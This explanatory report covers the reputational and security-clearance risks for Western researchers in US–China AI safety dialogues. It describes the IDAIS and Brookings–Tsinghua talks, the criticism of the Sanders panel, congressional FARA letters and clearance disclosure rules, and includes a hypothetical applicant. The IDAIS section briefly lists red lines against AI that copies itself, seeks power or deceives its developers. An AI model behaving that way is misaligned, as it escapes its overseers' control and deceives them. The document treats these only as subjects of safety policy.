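# Reputational and security risks of US–China AI safety dialogue for Western researchers

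## What the dialogues are and what they have produced

US–China AI safety dialogues are meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists, policy scholars, company staff and former officials discuss how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Topics include AI in nuclear command, terrorists who might use AI models to build biological weapons, and systems that deceive their developers. Most of the meetings are unofficial. They have been held since at least 2019, a period in which the US government restricted exports of AI chips to China and politicians came to describe AI as a race. A Western researcher who attends can therefore be called naive or accused of serving the Chinese government, and may have to explain the trip to a security-clearance investigator years later. How serious these risks are, and whether they are worth taking, depends partly on what happens at the meetings and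 which Chinese participants attend.

Diplomats sort such contacts into tracks. Track 1 means official talks between governments. In Track 1.5, some officials join otherwise unofficial talks. In Track II, experts speak for themselves, though some have links to their governments, often because they used to work there. Meetings do not always fit these labels. For example, an assistant chief executive of a Singaporean government agency signed one of the statements described below, at a meeting that otherwise looked like Track II.

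### A typical meeting

Usually a think tank or university on each side convenes the talks and a foundation funds them. The longest-running AI dialogue pairs the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Two private philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, funded it, and the teams met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

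A senior figure leads each side's delegation. Colin Kahl, under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, said he had headed the American team for a couple of years (event transcript, Brookings 2025). Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, helped lead the early rounds with John Allen, a retired US general who was then president of Brookings. The first three rounds lasted a day each and were held in Beijing, in Munich and then, because of the pandemic, online (Fu and Allen 2020, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*).

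Participants talk off the record, but that does not always keep their attendance secret. The National Committee on US–China Relations (NCUSCR) supports a similar dialogue on the digital economy, which covers semiconductors and telecoms as well as AI. After the October 2025 round, NCUSCR (2025) published a consensus agreement with recommendations for both governments and a list of the delegates. Under the stricter Chatham House rule, participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who attended. Anyone invited to a dialogue should find out which arrangement applies, because a critic or an investigator will find a published list first.

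Someone then briefs the governments, or tries to. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, explained the appeal for governments in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded alongside a UN conference. He said serving officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions and fifty-page studies, so they rely on outsiders who do. He added that governments keep "total deniability", so they can disown the result.

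### Two contrasting dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the most public of these efforts. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting in 2023: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI labs, runs the series. Participants usually spend a day or more on technical discussion, agree on a statement, and publish it under their names in English and Chinese.

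| Meeting | What the participants called for | Whom they met |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks | No separate meeting with officials reported |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks | Senior Chinese officials and chief executives |
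| Venice, September 2024 | Treating AI safety as a "global public good", with emergency agreements between states and more research on verification | Policymakers and other experts, among them a former president of Ireland |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety testing, and red lines that an international body would help to verify | Senior Chinese officials and technology executives |

As of July 2026 the IDAIS organisers listed no meeting after Shanghai. Their accounts mention senior Chinese officials at two of the four meetings and no serving American ones. This is partly because both of those meetings took place in China, but a hostile reader would still notice it. The organisers also report that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, but this is the organisers' own description, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything.

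The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Outsiders know little about most of them. The dialogue began with AI in military systems and has since taken up cyberattacks and biological weapons, particularly their use by terrorists and other non-state groups. It publishes mostly careful background work: essays by members of both delegations, and parallel glossaries in which each team explained what it meant by terms used in AI and national security. The glossaries matter because two militaries that mean different things by "human control" could agree on a sentence and then do different things.

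A participant's exposure depends on the dialogue. Researchers who sign an IDAIS statement take a public position, and their names appear beside those of Chinese company executives and a former vice-minister. Participation in the Brookings dialogue is less publicly visible, but it involves researchers in discussions about military AI.

There are other dialogues besides these two. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counts 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, cited that figure in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026.

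### Who the Chinese participants are

Most of the Chinese participants in IDAIS work at institutions that the state owns, funds or supervises. Tsinghua, like all Chinese public universities, has a Communist Party committee. Regular participants come from several of its institutes. Yao leads its computer-science institute and its AI college; Xue Lan directs its institute for international AI governance; and Xiao Qian, who spoke alongside Edelman at the UN conference, is deputy director of CISS.

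Zeng Yi, who signed the first three IDAIS statements, directs a research centre at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. He also heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which the city government backs. The chairman, director and founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) were among the signatories in Beijing. BAAI is a non-profit laboratory that the city and the science ministry supported from its founding. It also trains large models, so researchers who discuss safety with its staff are talking to people who build the technology. The same is true of signatories from private firms such as Zhipu AI and ByteDance.

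Since February 2025, several of these bodies have also belonged to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its founders presented it abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. It is a network of existing institutions and has no large staff of its own.

These ties are real, and many of the accusations against Western participants start from them, but they prove less than critics sometimes suggest. Most senior academics in China work for a public institution, so employment at one does little to show whether a scholar is giving private opinions or following instructions. It does mean that Western visitors should expect what they say to reach officials, which is much of what the organisers want. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter, fairly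 describes the views of such experts as separate from government policy but influential in the debate inside China.

### Whether the talks have changed anything

The usual example of success is the claim that the Brookings–Tsinghua talks led to the Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024, where American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI. The Geneva meeting is then said to have led to a statement later that year in which presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If both claims were true, the few professors and retired officials in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks would deserve some credit for a nuclear agreement.

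The evidence for the first link, from the Track II talks to Geneva, is thin. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the talks "helped lay the groundwork" for Geneva but gives no evidence, and it describes Geneva as a meeting about military AI. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024), an Associated Press report, describes a more general exchange about AI risk. It traces that exchange to a November 2023 meeting between Biden and Xi in San Francisco and does not mention Track II.

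The Brookings team's documented output is a paper setting out points of consensus from the dialogue, which Brookings published on 5 April 2024, less than six weeks before the official meeting in Geneva. Ryan Hass, a former US official who took part in the dialogue and wrote the paper with Kahl, said at the time that it was meant to support planning for that meeting. The two presidents had already agreed to hold official talks, so the paper could have influenced the agenda but not the decision to talk. Earlier private briefings might have influenced that decision too, but the only evidence for this is the word of people who were involved.

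The paper failed to align the two governments' agendas, if that was its purpose. Singer (2026) recalled in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. In the official summaries, Washington complained about China's misuse of AI, and Beijing complained about American "restrictions and pressure". Hass himself later called the meeting "shambolic" on the Brookings podcast and blamed poor diplomatic preparation.

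The evidence for the second link is slightly stronger. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had been discussing AI in military systems since 2019, so the subject matches, and Concordia AI states flatly in its newsletter that the Geneva talks "produced" the nuclear agreement. But it does not explain how, and an interval of a few months is weak evidence of cause. Kimmel mentions that the two governments set up a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, so officials had their own channel for discussing the subject. None of these accounts includes a memo or a serving negotiator's statement that a phrase came from a Track II paper, either of which would settle the question.

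Officials who can deny any connection with Track II will rarely credit it in public, so a successful dialogue and a useless one can leave much the same record. The participants' own confidence is not a good substitute for that record. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six people active in Track II or AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials gave only two topics better than even odds of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is too small to prove much, and all thirteen people came from one man's professional circle, but the gap is in the direction one would expect, since people who have sat through failed negotiations are likely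 to expect more failures.

Track II dialogues have at least maintained a group of people on both sides who know each other and have already argued over the terms. Whether that changed what either government did in 2024 is unknown.

### The official talks of 2026

After Geneva, the two governments held no formal AI talks for two years. In May 2026 Donald Trump visited Beijing, and he and Xi agreed to start an official AI dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. About four months later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, during the September round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

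At those talks, on 20 September, Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The American side kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments confirmed that they would set up an incident channel, as *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported. They also announced a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

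The administration has been careful about how far the dialogue goes. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Bessent sounded warmer in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

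The governments had promised another exchange by November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week after Bessent's speech they had still not announced a separate date, and no report of a separate session has appeared since. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's later statement that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. That would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the account comes from a television interview in which Bessent referred once to "any military decisions" and once to "major military actions". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

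People in Track II circles had already raised several of these items. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS had proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents, and Singer, who convenes Track II talks at the Carnegie Endowment, had urged the governments to start with testing. This overlap is better evidence of influence than anything from 2024, but it does not prove it, since hotlines are an old Cold War idea that Bessent's team could have reached unaided. For a researcher's reputation, the change may matter more than who gets credit for it. A conversation about AI testing is harder to call disloyal in itself when the Treasury Secretary says he expects to have one, although official approval of Track 1 does not cover what a private citizen says in Track II.

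Access is narrowing on the Chinese side as well. In July 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, met Chinese officials and think-tank experts on its first such visit in seven years, but could not get many of the meetings it wanted with leading technology companies. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, reported that the vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, called this "itself a data point". A year earlier, senior executives of Chinese technology companies had met the IDAIS scientists in Shanghai. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese companies had obvious reasons to avoid the commission that would not apply to a group of computer scientists. The commission reports to Congress on China's military and technology, and it arrived while the US was accusing the Chinese lab Moonshot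 AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. Analysts nonetheless told Razdan that the refusals reflected Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy, so a Western researcher planning a dialogue now cannot assume that company participants from last year will return.

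## Why participants are accused of naivety or of serving Beijing

The loudest recent attack on Americans for discussing AI safety with Chinese scientists followed a public event in Washington. On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel at the Capitol called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". The panelists included Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, both of whom have government ties, joined by video. The panel ran about 75 minutes and was streamed live, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

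The Chinese guests spoke mildly. In the transcript from Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Xue calls the idea of a US–China AI race an "inaccurate narrative" and proposes "safe zones" where the two countries could work together. Zeng warns that nobody has a practical way to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from causing catastrophe.

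### Who objected, and to whom

Critics objected to the panel before it began. In a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Sanders was asking foreigners to tell Americans how to regulate AI. Bessent wrote that the bigger danger was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called China's involvement "concerning". Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence contractor Palantir, told the same outlet that it was hard to know whether the American left was on China's side or just naive.

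Fox News described Sanders as "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". It also quoted a more measured critic, Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, who said he respected the senator's worries about AI but that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries" in discussing them. The Washington Post's editorial board titled its piece "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". Fox's *McCormick calls Sanders AI cooperation with China crazy* summarises an interview in which Senator Dave McCormick called hosting the panel "crazy", citing Chinese espionage and intellectual property theft. The Examiner's columnist used the phrase "useful idiot". Joe Grogan, a former Trump adviser, suggested in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* that one might wonder whose side Sanders was on.

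These critics were attacking Sanders and the two Chinese guests. Fox News mentioned Tegmark once, neutrally, as a speaker, and the columns in the Examiner and Townhall named neither him nor Krueger. Much of the hostility to Sanders also had other causes, which would apply to few computer scientists. A month earlier, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a ban on new AI data centres until Congress passes rules for the technology, and even Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called that "idiocy". Crooks and Liars (2026) reported that Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a "threat to national security" and brought up his Cold War visit to the Soviet Union.

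Tegmark did attract criticism by name, but it was about exaggerated fears of AI, not about China. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna mocked the panel on their podcast, grouping him with other "existential riskers" and regretting that Sanders was moving deeper into "the doomer space".

No public report links the panel to a lost job, grant or clearance for either researcher, and Tegmark was still a professor at MIT when Democracy Now! interviewed him about three months later. This is only modest reassurance for other researchers. Tegmark is well known and had protection on the political right, having appeared on the podcast of Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, on the same day as the panel. Krueger works in Canada. If an employer quietly turned down a younger researcher for similar contacts, the press would probably never hear of it.

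Some of the hostility reached AI safety advocates as a group. NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* follows Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI. The group is funded through a super PAC whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, Andreessen's firm, and Lonsdale. Leamer wrote that Sanders had let "2 members of CCP-controlled organizations" into the Capitol by video, and he shared posts accusing the senator of surrender. A New York Post column that quoted Leamer described believers in existential risk from AI as part of a coalition with Chinese government officials.

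NonZero is sympathetic to the two Western panellists, since both had been guests on its podcast, but it concedes that Leamer had not tried to get anyone fired and that it expected no blacklists. It expresses more concern about people of Chinese ancestry in American technology, who may feel that joining the argument is riskier for them than for others. Tegmark and Krueger's experience cannot show whether that feeling is justified.

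Sanders told reporters in reply that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American and Chinese scientists could sit down too, and that competition did not rule out cooperation on safety (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). His argument gained support on 14 May, 15 days after the panel, when Bessent said from the Beijing summit that American and Chinese delegations were discussing AI guardrails (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026).

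Bessent's two positions are compatible. He had objected to Chinese experts advising Americans on regulation, and in Beijing he argued that China wanted to talk because the United States was ahead. Some safety advocates take a similar view. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* that Washington must talk to Beijing "from a position of strength". Sanders had a much bigger goal, and three days before Bessent's interview he called for progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*.

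### How well the charges hold up

Critics insult participants, but they also make some arguments that deserve an answer. The most serious is that Beijing uses talks to stall, or to slow the United States down. Kimmel, who favours talks, sets out the sceptics' case that China has little reason to concede anything and that long negotiations delay changes it would dislike. Sceptics can also point to past experience. Xi's 2015 pledge not to support commercial cyber-theft was short-lived. China suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and when the US defence secretary tried the crisis line during the spy-balloon incident of 2023, the Chinese military did not connect the call.

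Stalling hurts the United States only if Washington holds back during the talks. Track II participants have nothing to hold back, and even in the official talks of September 2026 the American side excluded chip export controls from discussion. Kimmel himself answers that disputes over exports should stay in economic channels, which leaves dangers that both countries want to avoid. He adds that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing.

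According to a Bloomberg column carried by Jewish World Review, Chinese officials, for their part, fear that Washington will use AI safety, as it has used national security, to justify restrictions on China. If both sides' suspicions were correct, talks would restrain both countries, which is roughly what many of the scientists want.

The charge is much stronger against a measure that binds only Americans. Sanders's data-centre ban would apply whatever China did, and NonZero admits that companies could respond by building abroad. A researcher who appears beside the sponsor of such a bill can expect questions about it, even if the researcher came to discuss red lines for both countries.

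Another charge is that Chinese participants cannot speak freely, which is at least partly true. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in their guide for organisers, *International AI safety dialogues*, expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections on average than American participants. They thought these connections might limit what Chinese participants could say and affect how others interpreted their words, but did not consider this a reason to exclude them.

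Such limits matter for only some of what was said on the Sanders panel. When asked what China was doing about AI risks, Xue described a "multi-layer system" of regulation and conceded that it had "weaknesses and problems here and there", but he did not name any. A listener cannot tell whether he thinks well of the system or felt unable to criticise it. Zeng argued from results by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing that provably safe AI may be impossible. Anyone can check that argument, or reject it, without knowing who employs him. The charge therefore casts little doubt on technical discussion, but more on what a Western visitor concludes about Chinese policy or intentions.

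Shared vocabulary can also mislead. Kimmel points out that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology from foreign threats. A participant who reports agreement on "control" without having asked which meaning was intended deserves some of the criticism.

Critics can also accuse private experts of making foreign policy. Guest and colleagues warned in 2023 that officials might see a dialogue as an unauthorised attempt to influence foreign policy, and that outsiders might see it as improper engagement with adversaries, "hurting the careers or credibility of these participants". The Sanders affair, three years later, is an example of the second reaction, but not of a damaged career.

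The usual defence is that a professor cannot commit the United States to anything, and officials can ignore whatever a professor brings home. That is a good answer for a closed technical discussion, but a weaker one for a joint statement like those of IDAIS, whose signatories tell governments which institutions to build and have presented their views to senior Chinese officials. Such advocacy is open and common, but a participant who calls it pure science will sound evasive. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to run meetings as joint inquiry rather than negotiation, and to invite people from other countries so that the event looks less like a private US–China summit.

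Kimmel's poll offers a little evidence on the separate accusation of naivety. The Track II and AI safety participants were more hopeful than the former officials about nearly every topic, and also saw the topics as more urgent. Both groups scored each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. When Kimmel combined the two scores, the leading topics were AI-enabled chemical, biological and similar weapons, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors, and nuclear risk. He describes a proposal for the two countries to agree to pause AI training by 2029 as "wide-eyed".

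The poll covered seven former officials and six people in the other group, so one person changing a score from 1 to 5 would move the officials' average by more than half a point and the other group's by two-thirds of a point. Because the groups were so small, and because Kimmel found his participants through personal contacts and referrals, the poll cannot show what former officials in general believe. It also cannot show which group is right, because the pessimists may be judging AI by older failures and the optimists may never have experienced one. Both groups rated cooperation as valuable, which suggests that someone can doubt a dialogue's prospects and still think it worth having.

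### Calls for investigation

Republicans in Congress have sent the Justice Department three letters that worry people in this field. All three mention the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people to register if they do political work in the United States for a foreign principal. None asks the department to investigate a Track II dialogue.

Senator Ted Cruz wrote the earliest letter, dated 21 November 2024 and published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He argued that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit, should have registered as a foreign agent because it had commented on American policy, lobbied in Washington, spoken at a Senate forum and co-hosted a San Francisco conference with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz was concerned about European influence. He described China as the rival that would gain if Americans adopted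 European rules, and did not mention dialogue with it. He also criticised Yoshua Bengio, who had helped convene the first IDAIS meeting a year earlier, but for warning about automated fake news rather than for that meeting.

In *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, Senator Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee staff presented his letter as a request for a federal investigation, but the letter asks for documents to help with his own investigation. It set a deadline of 12 December, less than six weeks before the Biden administration left office. GovAI has continued to operate, and Kimmel ran his poll as a fellow there in 2026. The letter still matters for researchers who organise dialogues because Cruz argued in it that the academic exemption in the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) does not protect an organisation that also advocates policies.

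The closest example is a letter of 10 June 2026 in which Senator Tom Cotton asked the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, to investigate a campaign against American data centres (Cotton, 2026). Cotton attributed the campaign to a network led by the Chinese Communist Party, including non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai. He then cited the Sanders panel, noting that "two of the four panelists were Chinese government affiliates", but did not name Tegmark or Krueger. He mentioned the panel straight after a sentence about foreign-funded charities, which encourages readers to connect them, but he did not allege that anyone had paid for the panel. Nomani's (2026) Fox News report on the letter, *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*, likewise moved from protests against data centres to the panel.

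On 21 July Representative Lance Gooden and five colleagues sent Blanche a similar request (Representative Gooden's office, 2026). They cited concerns about Chinese and Russian state media, foreign money in American non-profits and, again, the Singham network, but did not mention the panel or any other dialogue with China. They also asked the department to examine whether groups that advocate publicly on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA. That wording could in principle cover a think tank that runs a China dialogue and also publishes on chip exports.

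Gooden's letter cites a Fox News report of 29 June that the department had opened a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding of left-wing groups. The report came 19 days after Cotton's letter, but the timing does not show that the letter prompted the investigation. The investigation concerns one businessman's donations, not scientists who meet Chinese colleagues. The danger for researchers is that a hostile reader will confuse the two. Coverage of Cotton's letter makes this easy, particularly when a researcher takes part in a dialogue and also campaigns against data centres.

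### The Pugwash conferences

American scientists who met Soviet colleagues during the Cold War faced similar suspicion. The Pugwash conferences, which began in Nova Scotia in 1957, grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In 1961 the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a staff analysis that treated the conferences as an opening for Soviet propaganda. The critics had some grounds for concern about the Soviet participants, who Guest and colleagues note were more closely connected to their government than the Americans were to theirs. Guest and colleagues compare this with the position of Chinese participants today.

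Some who attended still rose to senior government posts. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow went to the Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960, and early the next year both joined the Kennedy White House, Wiesner as science adviser and Rostow as deputy national security adviser. Both were already well connected, so their careers are a poor guide to what a junior scientist risked.

In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits Pugwash with influencing the treaties that limited nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defences, and the conventions against chemical and biological weapons. He presents IDAIS as a similar effort. He has an interest in the comparison, because he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice. Governments negotiated those treaties, and it is hard to tell how much the Pugwash conferences contributed. The same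 difficulty applies to the Brookings–Tsinghua talks and Geneva.

Still, the conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, and few people now describe them as a Soviet trick. That recognition came 38 years after the first meeting, and a similar delay would be too long for a scientist worried about a job application next spring.

### Support in Congress

Researchers had some political support before then. In April, Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* described Senator Sanders as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on AI risk. By 18 September, days before Xi's visit to Washington, 29 House Democrats were asking for something similar.

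Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, led their letter to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs. The signatories wanted shared red lines, a crisis channel and work on keeping advanced AI from third parties. They also asked the administration to help American and Chinese AI researchers talk to each other about safety, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

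That last request directly endorses the kind of contact that critics call naive or disloyal, and a participant can reasonably cite it. But no Republican signed the letter, so it may not impress a Republican official deciding whether to hire someone with a history of meetings in Beijing.

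## Clearance, law and travel: what to check before accepting

An official filling a political post can turn down someone who has been to Beijing without ever explaining why. By contrast, security clearances, which permit people to see classified information, follow published criteria. US adjudicators, the officials who decide on clearances, apply the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent.

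A researcher cannot get a clearance in advance as a precaution. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) explains that applicants must be US citizens and that a government agency must sponsor them for a job that needs classified access. Someone may therefore accept an invitation to a dialogue years before an adjudicator reviews it, so it is worth keeping the invitation, the agenda and a note of who paid.

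### What applicants must disclose

Most applicants still complete Standard Form 86 (SF-86). The White House budget office approved a replacement, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, in November 2023, and Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024) reported that it takes a new approach to foreign connections. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) states that investigators collected only a few hundred of the new forms between April and June 2026, and that the government plans to use the questionnaire for all vetting by September 2027. Applicants should check which form they have, because the wording below comes from the SF-86.

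The relevant questions cover the previous seven years. On the 2016 version of the form published by NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, applicants list every conference, seminar or meeting they attended outside the United States, unless they went on official US government business. They also explain any later contact with foreigners that resulted. Meetings in neutral countries count, so applicants would list the IDAIS meeting in Venice just as they would the one in Shanghai.

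Applicants also list their foreign trips. For each country, they must say whether border or security officials questioned or searched them beyond normal customs checks, and whether anyone showed "undue interest" in them or their job. They must also report job offers and consulting invitations from foreign nationals, even those they declined.

Another question covers contact with a foreign government or its representatives, in the United States or abroad, apart from routine visa applications and border crossings. Anyone who talked to a serving Chinese official at a dialogue should answer yes. It is less clear whether a professor at a Chinese state university counts as a government representative. An applicant who is unsure should ask the sponsoring agency and explain the contact on the form.

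The hardest question is about personal relationships. Applicants must list foreign nationals with whom they have "close and/or continuing contact" and to whom they, or a spouse or partner, are "bound by affection, influence, common interests, and/or obligation" (quoted in ClearanceJobs, *Has the definition of a reportable foreign contact changed*, 2019). According to a 2018 legal analysis from ClearanceJobs, fleeting or arm's-length contacts need not go in this part of the form. A regular co-author would probably count, because a shared research problem is a common interest, but a scientist met once over lunch probably would not. Colleagues who have become US citizens, including those born in China, are not foreign nationals for this purpose and do not belong on the list.

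### What Guideline B covers

Under Guideline B, which covers foreign influence, foreign contacts are a concern if they divide someone's allegiance, or if a foreign government or other foreign interest could use them to manipulate or pressure that person. Adjudicators also consider the country, including whether it is known to target Americans for sensitive information, so this factor weighs against contacts in China from the start.

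A professional contact can be disqualifying if it creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation or pressure. A connection can also be disqualifying if it might make someone want to help a foreign colleague by passing on protected information or technology. Failing to report a contact when required and unauthorised association with a suspected foreign intelligence employee are also grounds for disqualification.

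Several conditions count in the applicant's favour:

- the relationship, or the foreign contact's position, makes it unlikely that the applicant will ever have to choose between foreign and American interests
- the applicant has little sense of obligation to the contact, or has deep and long-standing ties in the United States
- the contact is casual and infrequent
- the contact was on US government business, or the head of an agency approved it
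- the applicant promptly followed any reporting rules that applied

Adjudicators then weigh the whole person, including how recent the conduct was and what motivated it. If any doubt remains, they must refuse.

### An invented example

Claire, a hypothetical applicant, is a US citizen with no relatives or property abroad. Her own university paid for her to attend an AI safety dialogue in Singapore, and a Chinese university paid for her flight and hotel when she attended another in Beijing. She now messages a Tsinghua professor every week about how to test whether AI models deceive their users. A US defence agency has offered her a job that requires a security clearance.

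Claire lists both meetings, both trips and her later contact with the professor. She should also name him as a continuing contact, since they write every week and share a research interest. She should mention the free flight and hotel when she describes the Beijing trip, even if no question asks about them.

Her weekly messages matter most, followed by the paid trip and then the two meetings she attended. Because of the messages, she can't use the easiest defence, that the contact is casual and infrequent, and has to rely on the nature of the relationship and her ties at home. It would help if the two discuss only published research and she has kept the messages. A flight and a hotel room are hardly a "substantial" financial interest, but an adjudicator might still ask whether she feels she owes her hosts something, or whether they were cultivating her.

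Claire appears to have a reasonable case, but not a safe one. The table shows how other facts would probably change it.

| If instead... | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Claire deliberately leaves the professor off the form | Much worse. Deliberate omission is a separate ground for refusal under Guideline E, on personal conduct |
| The professor also works for a military laboratory or an intelligence service | Much worse, especially if she knew |
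| He has asked her for unpublished results | Worse, because it suggests that he may be trying to exploit her |
| She holds a paid post at his university | Worse, because she has a financial reason to please it |
| Her parents live in Beijing | Much worse. This would probably outweigh the dialogues |
| The messages stopped three years ago | Better, although she must still disclose the contact |
| A US agency formally approved the contact | Better. This is one of the listed mitigating conditions |

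### How strictly adjudicators apply the rules

Family ties abroad can count heavily against an applicant for a clearance. In *ISCR Case No. 24-02253*, administrative judge Foreman (2026) refused a clearance to an Iraqi-born US citizen who wanted to work as a linguist for an American defence contractor. He held that people with relatives in a hostile country bear a "very heavy burden" of showing that that country cannot influence them or their families. He accepted that Iraq itself might not be hostile, but applied the standard because powerful groups there are.

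The man's parents, siblings, wife and children lived in Iraq, and he was in weekly contact with his parents and siblings. Foreman found that the man could not be expected to resist pressure aimed at them. But Foreman rejected the government's separate claim that the man's move back to Iraq showed a preference for a foreign country, because merely living abroad does not meet any of the listed conditions. The man had applied in September 2023 and got his answer almost two and a half years later.

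The case is an imperfect guide for AI researchers because it concerned family in Iraq, not colleagues in China. Under the guidelines, a professional contact is probably easier to explain than a parent. How much easier is unsettled, since no decision about a participant in an AI safety dialogue appears to have been published.

In 80,000 Hours' career guide *China-related AI safety and governance*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that spending significant time in China, or keeping close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make a US security clearance harder to get. The guide also cites unnamed people who said that a background in China, possibly even a visit, could rule someone out of some Western government jobs.

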